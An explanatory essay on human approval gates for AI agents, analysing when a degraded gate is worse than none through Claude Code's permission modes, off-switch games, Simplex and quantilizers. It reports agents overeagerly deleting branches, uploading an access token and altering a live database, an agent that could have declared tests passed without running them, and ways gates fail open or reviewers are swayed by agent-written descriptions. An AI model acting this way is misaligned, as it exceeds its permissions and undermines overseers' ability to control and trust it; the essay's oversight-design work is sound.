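# Human approval gates for AI: whether a failed gate is worse than no gate, and how to design for a known fallback

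## What an approval gate is, and why its failure is said to cost nothing

An approval gate is a step at which an AI system's proposed action waits until a person approves or rejects it. The action might be a shell command, a payment, an email or a change to a database. Gates are one form of "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data.

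Many people recommend approval gates. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls the user's authorisation of important actions "a standard way to limit egregious failures" of AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build mechanisms through which agents must pause and request human input, though it accepts that nobody can approve every step of a long chain of actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says human reviewers can be useful where wrong decisions do serious harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing, but are often impractical. It also warns that people tend to trust an AI system more than they should.

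That tendency raises the question of whether a gate whose reviewer has stopped paying attention and approves everything makes a system less safe than having no gate. One common answer is that it cannot, because a useless check removes no protection.

### One request, from proposal to record

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A programmer gives it a task in plain language, and Claude, the model inside it, reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's machine. In what Anthropic's permissions guide calls Manual mode, many of those commands need the programmer's approval before they run. Suppose Claude has edited some code and now proposes `npm test`, which runs the project's automated tests.

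Before the programmer sees anything, Claude Code checks the command against a list of rules. It looks first for a rule that denies the command, then for one that requires asking the programmer, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. Some read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally run without a prompt. `npm test` is not among them, so if no rule covers it, Claude Code stops, shows the command with a short description ("Run the test suite"), and asks whether the programmer wants to proceed. If the organisation has switched on logging, each answer is recorded separately.

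| The programmer's answer | What happens to the command | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It runs once | accept, `user_temporary` |
| Yes, and don't ask again | It runs, and a saved rule lets matching commands run unasked in later sessions | accept, `user_permanent`; for later matches, `config` |
| No | It does not run; Claude receives the programmer's comment, if there is one | reject, `user_reject` |
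| Dismisses the prompt | It does not run | reject, `user_abort` |

These labels come from Anthropic's guide to monitoring. The log entry for the decision also includes the time and the name of the tool. If the command runs, another entry adds whether it succeeded and how long it took. The text of the command appears only if someone has turned on more detailed logging. Neither entry shows whether the programmer read the command, and the decision is logged as "accept, `user_temporary`" whether they studied it or hit the key by reflex. An optional tracing feature times the wait for a decision. This is about the closest the record comes to measuring attention, but a long wait may only mean that the programmer had stepped away.

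An approval gate holds a command until a person approves it. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, there is no gate, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as "notification rather than control".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode instead of manual mode, so an automated classifier would review each action instead of the programmer. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where a failed gate would do the most harm.

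### Proposer, reviewer, baseline, degraded gate

The *proposer* is whoever produces the actions that reach the gate. In the example, this includes Claude and the people who build, configure and instruct it. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds and runs the product around it, and the user who gives it a goal. Any of them can make a harmful proposal more or less likely.

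An AI agent can propose a harmful action without malice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributed all of these to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative the user had not intended. It lists three other possible causes of dangerous actions: honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a model pursuing its own goal. At the time of writing, Anthropic reported that it was not seeing the last of these in practice.

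The *reviewer* is the person who approves or rejects the agent's work at the gate. With a coding agent, the programmer usually both writes the instruction and reviews the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes this as blurring the line between user and overseer. A careless programmer can therefore write a faulty instruction and then approve the faulty result.

The *catch rate*, written c, is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer rejects. A *degraded gate* still runs and records approvals, but it stops few or none of the harmful actions its designers meant it to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs to be effective, which is adequate information to judge the action, enough time to study it, the power to step in, and some way to change the result. Without these, approval becomes "largely formal". For instance, if the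 reviewer no longer has time to study the action, the prompt for `npm test` and the log look the same as before.

The *baseline* is what one compares a failed gate with. One baseline is having no gate, which Claude Code offers as a setting. Its `bypassPermissions` mode skips the prompts, and Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage. One could also compare a failed gate with taking no action, or with the manual process that came before the agent. The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict, as Anthropic found with its own classifier, which missed 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic judged the classifier a substantial improvement for someone who had been skipping the prompts, but it was arguably a step backwards for someone who had been checking every action carefully.

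### The claim at its strongest

People who make this claim usually compare a failed gate with no gate at all. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands in a month, and 10 of them would do harm. All 10 run if there is no gate, and the same 10 run if a reviewer approves everything. If the reviewer rejects one of the harmful commands, 9 run.

In general, let H be the number of harmful proposals and c the fraction of them that the reviewer catches. H harmful actions go ahead without a gate, and (1 − c)H go ahead with one. Since c can't be negative, (1 − c)H is never more than H, and the two are equal only if c is zero or there was nothing harmful to catch. So any attention at all is a gain, and complete inattention is no worse than having no gate.

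This argument is stronger than it may look because it doesn't assume that reviewers are good at their job. The paid testers in an Anthropic experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and by this argument even they were worth having. The reason a reviewer fails doesn't matter either, since boredom, overload and ignorance can all push c towards zero but not below it. Gates can also cause delay and block harmless actions, but a reviewer who approves everything does so quickly and blocks nothing. Decision theorists would say that having the gate *weakly dominates* not having it, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better.

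The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the same H with and without the gate. It rests on the unstated assumption that the gate changes nothing except whether a reviewer can block harmful proposals. The agent is assumed to make the same harmful proposals in both cases, at the same rate and with the same consequences.

A dominance argument works only if the choice doesn't affect which case occurs. A student might reason that she will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, and that in both cases an evening off is more pleasant than an evening of study. She is right about each case, but her conclusion doesn't follow, because studying affects whether she passes.

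The premise is unsafe for real gates because people know they are there. The programmer knows that the prompt will appear, as do the people who configure the agent, and managers may have agreed to use the agent only because a person approves what it does. The premise would be safe enough for a gate that nobody knew about, such as a reviewer someone had quietly added for one afternoon.

### Christiano's apathetic overseer

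The idea that an inattentive overseer does little damage resembles a serious proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to give these ratings, which are hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once while spending his time on other things.

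Christiano argues that such a design would "fail gracefully". If Hugh were extremely apathetic and judged proposed actions only superficially, Arthur "would just behave lackadaisically" rather than energetically pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values. People would soon notice the mistake, unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. Christiano contrasts this with an agent given a slightly wrong goal, which would have a motive to hide the problem and act against its users.

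In Arthur's design, a bored reviewer gets a sloppy agent rather than a hostile one because Arthur acts only on predicted approval. When Hugh's standards sink, Arthur's efforts sink with them. An approval gate lacks this protection because approval comes last, after the agent's training, the user's instruction or an attacker's planted text has already produced the proposal. When the reviewer's attention fades, the gate catches fewer bad proposals, but the agent is just as able to carry them out. If a distracted reviewer approves an overeager agent's plan to delete the remote branches, the agent will delete them competently.

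An agent with aims of its own adds a further difficulty, because it can advance those aims by presenting its proposals in ways that win approval. Anthropic guarded against this in auto mode by removing Claude's messages and its descriptions of commands before the classifier sees them, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. The person at a manual prompt does see the description, and a phrase like "Run the test suite" can reassure them whatever the command below it would do.

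Christiano anticipated part of this, noting that Arthur might use goal-directed reasoning to predict Hugh's ratings and so have goals internally after all. He thinks one could make the internal steps approval-directed too, but leaves open whether this is realistic, which he calls "probably the most important follow-up question". It was still open in 2026, when Steven Byrnes wrote in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* that building such an agent "sounds much simpler than it is".

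Christiano also recommends something much like a gate. In high-stakes settings, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it only believes it knows. So the essay does not support doing without the real overseer when the stakes are high. Designers would have to build graceful failure into the agent, and adding an approval prompt to a different sort of agent does not provide it.

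### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed something much closer to an actual gate in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). Schulman worried that even if alignment goes mostly well, there will be strong economic reasons to let AI systems run companies, and perhaps militaries and governments, once they outperform people at basically all jobs. Schulman proposed building capable systems with a "leash", a limit on their autonomy that requires them to ask a human for approval before any consequential action.

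The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay". The AI might have to teach them some background first, or even quiz them on it. Someone would also have to define which actions are "consequential". Schulman suggested transactions above a certain value and actions that significantly affect a person, such as firing them. Even a simple version would be useful against phishing, since people would want an assistant to ask before it spent their money or gave their credentials to another site.

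Schulman introduced the idea as "deeply flawed in its own ways" and named two flaws. There would be a lot of pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. Schulman was more concerned that regulators, once involved, would feel pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they should be able to do. As an example, Schulman said the New York subway still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every occupation won similar protection, much of the benefit of AI would disappear.

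Schulman worried that people would take the leash off, or that regulators would make it too restrictive. The leash could also stay on but no longer restrain the model, which the quiz is meant to prevent. But the quiz is probably the slowest part of the design, and a company under the pressure Schulman describes could drop it, keep the button, and still tell people that a human approves every important decision. Another weakness is that Schulman's leash relies on the model to restrain itself, whereas Claude Code's permission rules constrain the model from outside. Relying on the model is reasonable if alignment has gone well, as Schulman supposes, but much less so if people want a gate because they distrust the model's aims.

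A failed approval gate would be no worse than no gate if nothing else had changed because of it, but the gate can change people's behavior in three ways. Proposers may become less careful and submit riskier actions because they expect somebody to catch the bad ones. Reviewers may stop checking both the approval prompts and the finished work, which they would have checked if there had been no gate. Outsiders such as managers, regulators and customers may be falsely reassured by a person's name on the approval, and let the system do things they would never otherwise have allowed.

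## Choosing the baseline and what happens in each kind of failure

In the earlier example of 1,000 commands a month, a reviewer who approves everything lets all 10 harmful ones run, as if there were no gate. If the company would otherwise have left the agent switched off, the failed gate leaves it with 10 more harmful commands, but also 990 useful ones. If its staff used to do the same work by hand and made 4 harmful mistakes a month, the failed gate leaves it with 6 more. So someone who says a failed gate does no damage has to name the baseline and check that the system drops to it when the gate fails.

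### Four baselines

The first baseline is to let the agent act without review. This option is nearly always available and needs no setup, and many people choose it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts bypassed. An unreviewed agent can still be restricted. Claude Code, for example, enforces rules that deny particular actions even in bypass mode.

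Another baseline is that nothing happens. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is close to this. It refuses every action that would otherwise have needed a prompt and runs only what someone approved beforehand. This baseline loses the useful work the agent would have done, and it is safe only where waiting is safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started, and blocking a security update leaves the vulnerability unpatched.

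People could also do the task as they did before the agent was introduced. That is slower and costs wages, and people make mistakes too. It requires staff with the time, access and knowledge to do the work, so a company loses this baseline if it cuts the team or if the team gets out of practice.

Finally, a simple trusted controller could take over. This is a small program with fixed rules, such as one that pays only invoices matching an existing order. It can act immediately with nobody present, but someone has to build and test it in advance. It also handles only a narrow part of the agent's job.

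When something goes wrong, a gate that *fails closed* blocks the action, and people or a simple controller can then pick up the work. A gate that *fails open* lets the agent act without review.

### Six ways a gate can fail

The reviewer may not reply, a failure that a timer alone can detect. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that an agent can stall indefinitely without a time limit. It recommends setting a limit, passing late requests to a second reviewer or a manager, and otherwise defaulting to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action.

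If the gate's own software breaks down, the result depends on how the rest of the system treats a missing answer. When Claude Code relies on Anthropic's servers to check an action and gets no verdict, it denies the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue, which Jarmak built and then audited, that did the opposite. Missing components let scripts bypass the path where they should have waited for a person. A breakdown can also be partial and silent. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automated checks of agents' work, describes a measurement that worked for one kind of gate but returned nothing for the others, without any error.

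Someone may disable the gate, either by switching it off or by writing an approval rule so broad that hardly anything reaches the reviewer. AWS advises against wildcard approval rules because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations. Software can easily detect a changed setting, but detection only helps if the software can refuse the change or if someone other than the person who made it is watching. If a project's own settings files tell Claude Code to bypass permissions, it ignores the instruction and starts the session in Manual mode. The gate therefore stays on when a programmer opens a stranger's project that contains such a setting.

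If the reviewer approves by reflex, every part of the gate still works, and the approval arrives on time, from the right person, for the right action.

The reviewer may lack the information to judge. AWS says review becomes "a formality" when the reviewer sees only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the likely consequences. Software can refuse an approval when a required item is missing, such as the list of changed lines or the name of the database, but it generally can't tell whether the items are enough for the reviewer to judge the action, or whether the agent's summary is misleading.

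Lastly, the action that runs may differ from the one the reviewer approved, or other actions may run before the reviewer has decided. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Suppose an agent decides in a single step to refund a customer and to email them that the refund is on its way. The framework holds the refund for approval, but the email goes out while the reviewer is still reading. If the reviewer then rejects the refund, the customer has already received a false promise.

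Khan calls this a "sibling leak" and found it in all five frameworks that have a gate before execution. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own path did. No reviewer could have stopped a leaked action, because it finished before the framework could accept an answer.

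The leak happens only when an agent bundles actions together, and how often agents do this depends on the model and the task. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which did not trigger the flaw. Khan also found that LangGraph could carry out an action twice if the action came just before the approval request in the same step, and that in some frameworks an action could still take effect after the system reported a timeout. A designer who sets a time limit should therefore also check that the action stops.

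Software can detect a mismatch by comparing what is about to run with what the reviewer saw. Claude Code does something similar in auto mode, where it can deny an action whose input changed after the server's review. Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every action with an outside effect must pass through. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it protects only if actions can't bypass it.

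| Failure | What the software can detect | Baseline the system can reach |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | A deadline passes without an answer | Nothing happens; people or a simple controller can then take over |
| Outage of the gate software | A missing answer, if a separate component is waiting for one | The same; otherwise the agent acts unreviewed |
| Disabled gate | A changed setting or an over-broad rule | The same, if the software refuses the change or someone else is alerted; otherwise the agent acts unreviewed |
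| Reflexive approval | Nothing unusual | The agent acts unreviewed |
| Reviewer lacks information | A missing item, but usually not an inadequate or misleading one | Nothing happens if an item is missing; otherwise the agent acts with little or no real review |
| Executed action differs from the approved one | A mismatch, if something compares the two before execution | Nothing happens; otherwise the agent takes an action that nobody reviewed |

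### Why reflexive approval can't fail closed

A gate can fail closed only if the system can observe something that triggers the block. Suppose a rule decides whether to run or block an action based on all the information the software has about the approval, including who gave it, when, and for which action. If a careful reviewer and an inattentive one leave the same evidence, the rule can't block the inattentive reviewer's approvals without also blocking the careful reviewer's.

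A limit on the approval rate wouldn't solve this problem. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through reflexively. But a perfect reviewer of the 1,000 commands would reject the 10 harmful ones and approve the other 990, a rate of 99%. An alarm set at 98% would go off for the perfect reviewer but not for the average user. A minimum reading time wouldn't solve the problem either, because a reviewer can wait without paying attention.

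A designer may specify that the action will be blocked if the gate fails. That rule can cover a crash or a missing reply, but when the reviewer approves by reflex, the agent still acts unreviewed. To improve on this, the organisation can gather new evidence about the reviewer, for instance with seeded tests, which put known harmful items in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. Or the designer can add a limit that holds regardless of what the reviewer does.

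### Fail-safe defaults and the missing program

Security engineers follow a principle called *fail-safe defaults*, which dates from 1965. It holds that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it, rather than grant access unless there is a reason to refuse.

A mechanism that grants permission and one that checks for reasons to refuse look equivalent when they work, but they fail differently. A fault in the first tends to make it refuse things it should allow, and people soon complain. A fault in the second tends to make it allow things it should block, which can go unnoticed for a long time because normal work carries on.

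A missing program was enough to disable a gate in one of Jarmak's own systems. The gate was a *hook*, which *YUL* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, describes as a command that the user has the agent's surrounding software run at fixed points in the agent's work. A hook that runs before an action can allow or block it, and the model can't control whether the hook runs. Jarmak's hook was meant to stop an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the bug it was trying to fix. But the hook depended on another program, and when that program was missing from the machine, the hook stopped enforcing the rule, so the agent could change code without reproducing the bug.

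This gate checked for evidence rather than a person's approval, but an approval prompt that depends on a missing program can fail in the same way. The hook was still installed, so an inventory of safeguards would have counted it. Jarmak recorded it as failing open instead of counting it as protection, and notes that a single case can't show how common the problem is. A fail-safe version would let the agent edit code only after the hook had returned a positive result, so a missing program would block the edit. *Bounded Loops* gives the same advice for gates in general: "make refusal the default for what cannot be checked".

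A gate that refuses by default can block work that should pass. *IACDM* (2026), which describes a method for developing software with AI, reports on a gate that its developers had hardened so that a separate process had to observe the tests passing, and an agent could no longer just declare that they had. In a trial, the gate blocked four projects whose tests had passed, because it couldn't read their output. This is the better kind of fault to have, since somebody notices it. But if it happens often, people will be tempted to turn the gate off, which would leave the agent acting unreviewed.

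### Claude Code's fallback to manual approval

Claude Code's auto mode has a public fallback rule. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer to approve actions. Users can't change these numbers. When the programmer approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

By Anthropic's figures, this hands control from the stronger reviewer to the weaker one. In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and paid testers caught 13.6%. There is still a case for the rule. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, which the programmer may be able to supply. The programmer may also look harder than the testers did, having normally seen notices about the blocked actions, whereas the testers had no warning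 of a dangerous command. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. But a programmer who approves by reflex could let through the kind of action the classifier had been stopping.

The rule also depends on someone being there to respond. In automated runs that have no way to prompt anyone, the fallback is that the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the rest of the task.

The rule counts blocks, so it responds to a classifier that blocks too often. If the classifier began to miss dangerous actions, it would block less and the count would never reach three. Claude Code can detect when the classifier returns no verdict, and then denies the action. But it can't detect a wrong "allow", which looks the same as a right one. Automating the reviewer can raise the catch rate considerably, but some failures still can't be detected.

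### Simplex: a trusted controller takes over

Engineers who build control systems face a similar problem when they want to use a powerful controller that nobody can prove safe, such as a neural network. Crenshaw (2008) traces one solution, the Simplex architecture, to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The design pairs the powerful controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The goal is to combine the safety of the simple controller with the features of the powerful one.

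Simplex relies on the idea of a *recoverable region*. This is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The design then works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The switching logic works out which states the command could lead to before the next check.
3. If all of those states are in the recoverable region, the command goes ahead.
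4. If any of them is outside, the simple controller takes over while the system is still in a state it can handle.

Let R be the recoverable region and N(x, u) the set of states that command u could produce from the current state x. The advanced controller keeps control as long as every state in N(x, u) is in R.

This condition depends on the state of the system, not on how well the advanced controller or anyone supervising it is working, so the switch doesn't have to detect inattention. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills from an account that holds $100,000, and the company must pay $60,000 in wages on Friday. The recoverable region is any balance of at least $60,000. The agent proposes a payment of $30,000, and a bored reviewer approves it without reading it. The payment goes through, leaving $70,000. The agent then proposes a payment of $20,000, and the reviewer approves that without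 reading it too. This payment would leave only $50,000, so the switching logic stops it and hands the account to a simple program that pays only wages, which the remaining $70,000 covers.

The protection covers only what the designers wrote into the region. If the $30,000 went to a fraudster, the switch wouldn't have detected the fraud, because the company could still pay its staff. The designers also need to be right about how the system behaves. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical fault can change the system so much that the original simple controller no longer works for it. Similarly, the account's $60,000 limit would be wrong if the wage bill went up and nobody updated the limit.

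Verifying the simple controller in advance can also be difficult. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops that requirement and uses checks made while the system is running instead. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.)

For a coding agent, it is much harder to say which states are recoverable. One reasonable test is whether someone could restore everything from a backup. Deleting a remote branch would pass if there were another copy that the agent couldn't delete. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data, so the backup did not provide a guaranteed fallback.

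### Quantilizers: a floor with a proof

Whereas Simplex limits the states a system can enter, a *quantilizer* limits how far an agent can depart from some familiar way of behaving. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the result.

The designer chooses a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour. It might come from records of how staff handled the same task. The agent ranks the actions by how well they seem to serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-looking 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the base behaviour, and as q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the action that looks best.

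Taylor proved that the expected cost of a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base behaviour, so long as no cost is negative. A quantilizer chooses only from a fraction q of the base distribution, so it takes action a with probability at most γ(a)/q, where γ(a) is the action's base probability. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by the action's cost and summing over all actions gives the bound.

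Suppose staff choose equally often among 1,000 possible actions. One causes $10,000 of damage and the others cause none, so the expected cost is $10 per decision. Suppose also that the damaging action scores highest on the agent's measure.

| Agent | Chance of the damaging action | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates staff (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | $10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | $100 |
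| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | $1,000 |
| Always takes the top-ranked action | Certain | $10,000 |

If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sits behind a gate and the reviewer approves everything, the expected damage is at most ten times what the staff would cause, even if neither the agent nor the reviewer knows which actions are damaging. The failed gate therefore has a known worst case relative to people doing the task as before. But ten times the old rate of damage may be unacceptable, and a larger q tightens the bound only by making the agent more like the staff it was meant to improve on.

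The proof also depends on the base behaviour being reasonably safe. If ordinary actions already have a high expected harm, limiting the agent to a multiple of that harm gives little protection. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions often have very high or very low value. The agent might then keep much of the harm in the base behaviour but lose the benefits that balanced it.

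Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. Two separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base behaviour, and three can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely. If the costs of the separate actions add up, the total is still at most ten times the base total. But it can exceed that limit if the harm comes from the combination, as when several harmless-looking edits together open a security hole. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but assumes that costs are independent, as in the additive case.

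*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's theoretical guarantee is useful only if there is an upper limit on how much good an action can do beyond what the agent's measure captures. Without that limit, a few very good actions might offset some terrible ones, making the demonstrations look acceptable on average, and a quantilizer could select the terrible ones. In practice, quantilizers are also approximations because they learn the base behaviour from a limited number of examples.

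Carey trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks in which the agent's measure of success was misleading. In one, a car had to leave a valley but scored points for being far to the right, so an agent that maximised the score stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. The quantilizers did better than the maximising agent at all three tasks. One of them, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation at a task with a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two. A designer who can already get an agent to imitate careful staff may therefore gain little from a quantilizer, and gives up some safety by using one.

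## Calculating when a degraded gate is worse than none

Whether a failed gate causes more or less harm than letting the agent act without review depends on how much the reviewer still catches and how much riskier the proposals become because the gate exists. A well-known model from AI safety research varies the reviewer but keeps the proposals fixed. If the proposals are fixed, a gate whose reviewer approves everything provably does no harm.

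### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, where a negative U means harm. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot chooses whichever option it expects to be best for the person. The person knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each value is.

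A perfect reviewer approves when U is positive and rejects when it is negative, so each proposal yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The expected value of asking is then E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. A reviewer who approves everything yields E[U], the same as if the robot acted without asking. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U, a perfect reviewer never lowers the expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

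Suppose that, of the earlier 1,000 commands a month, each of the 990 harmless ones is worth $10 and each of the 10 harmful ones costs $500. With no gate, the agent produces $9,900 of benefit and $5,000 of damage, or $4,900 net. A perfect reviewer raises the net to $9,900, while one who approves everything leaves it at $4,900.

If each harmful command cost $1,500, the company would lose $5,100 a month on the agent with or without that reviewer, so it would do better to switch the agent off.

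### Reviewers who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that asking beats the better of the other two options by

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the gain from the person's judgement. The second is the value the overrides would lose if they were random. When the robot is nearly sure what to do and the person's choices barely depend on U, the second term is larger and asking the person does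 harm.

The person in this model errs mostly in unimportant cases and is always more likely to reject a harmful action than to approve it. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which no setting of the model's error parameter can reproduce. The model therefore poorly describes someone who approves by reflex.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model a reviewer who can make any pattern of errors. Their formula implies that asking for approval beats acting without it only if correct rejections avoid more damage than wrong rejections lose in value. In the example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful commands saves $680 a month on average, but wrongly rejecting 68 of the 990 harmless ones would cancel that saving. Wrong rejections can therefore make a gate worse than none even when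 the proposals stay the same, though not if the reviewer approves everything.

Asking for approval of every action can be a mistake when neither the person nor the AI has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The code and the system are each equally likely to be old or new. Old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. New code gains 5 points on the new system, but it crashes the old one and loses 5.

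If the assistant always asks, the person's best response is to approve only on the new system, and the average result is 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 7/4 points. If it never asks, the average is 1/2 point. In this example, a gate on every action is better than no gate, but a gate only on new code is better than either.

These models vary what the reviewer knows and how well the reviewer chooses. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a person who picks more or less at random between options of similar value. But in every version, the action's value, U, is drawn at random before the agent decides whether to ask, from a distribution that doesn't depend on whether the off switch exists. The proof that a useless reviewer does no harm holds only when that distribution is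 fixed.

### The break-even point

Now let the gate change behaviour. Suppose an agent makes H harmful proposals a month without a gate. With the gate there, the people who instruct and configure it take less care, and the number rises to (1 + k)H, where k is the relaxation. The reviewer catches a share c of these, so (1 + k)(1 − c)H go through. Dividing by H gives the harm relative to having no gate:

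(1 + k)(1 − c).

The gate is no worse than none if this is at most 1. Rearranging gives

c ≥ k/(1 + k).

A gate is worse than none unless the reviewer catches at least as many harmful proposals as the gate has added. If 10 harmful proposals a month become 12, then k is 0.2, and the reviewer must catch 2 of the 12, or about 17%. This share is a little less than k because the 2 can be any of the 12, including those the agent would have made without the gate.

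If c is zero, any positive k makes the gate harmful. The gate is equivalent to having none, as in the earlier dominance argument, only when k is zero. But k could be negative. Some people prepare their work more carefully when they expect somebody to look at it, and if that effect outweighed the ones that make k positive, even a reviewer who caught nothing would be worth having.

A gate is worse than none when the relaxation, k, exceeds c/(1 − c). The catch rates in this table come from Anthropic's experiment, in which the testers did worse as sessions went on.

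| Reviewer | Catch rate (c) | Largest tolerable rise in harmful proposals (k) | What 10 harmful proposals could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 5% | 10.5 |
| Testers overall | 0.136 | 16% | 11.6 |
| Testers early in a session | 0.17 | 20% | 12 |
| Automated classifier | 0.89 | about 810% | 91 |

At low catch rates, the tolerable relaxation is roughly the catch rate itself, so a weak gate has almost no margin. If k is 10%, the gate lets through 9% less harm than no gate early in the session, but about 5% more after 50 prompts. At an 89% catch rate, people would have to become extremely careless before the gate did net harm, so the exact value of k matters much less.

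### Larger permissions and wider use

A gate can also lead people to give an agent more power. A manager who would not let an unreviewed agent touch the production database may allow it when a person approves each change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level. In that case, the manager has given database access to an agent that is effectively unreviewed.

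To include this, let s be the average damage of a harmful action relative to what it would be without the gate, and let v be the number of actions relative to what it would be without the gate. If k now counts only the rise per action, total harm relative to no gate is

v × s × (1 + k)(1 − c).

Suppose a company runs its agent 50% more because a person is checking it (v = 1.5), wider permissions raise the average damage by 20% (s = 1.2), and people propose 10% more harmful actions per thousand (k = 0.1). Together, these changes would multiply total harm by 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98 if the reviewer caught nothing. The reviewer would have to catch about half of all harmful actions to bring total harm back to its level with no gate. With a catch rate of 13.6%, harm is 71% higher than with no gate.

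Severity needs a unit that can be multiplied, such as dollars or hours of lost service. Anthropic graded real sessions on a severity scale from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to the whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. This scale can rank incidents, but it doesn't show how many times worse one incident is than another.

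The terms also affect one another, because more actions mean more requests to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request, down to a floor of 20%. The simulation covered 125 agent actions, many deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous actions through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through.

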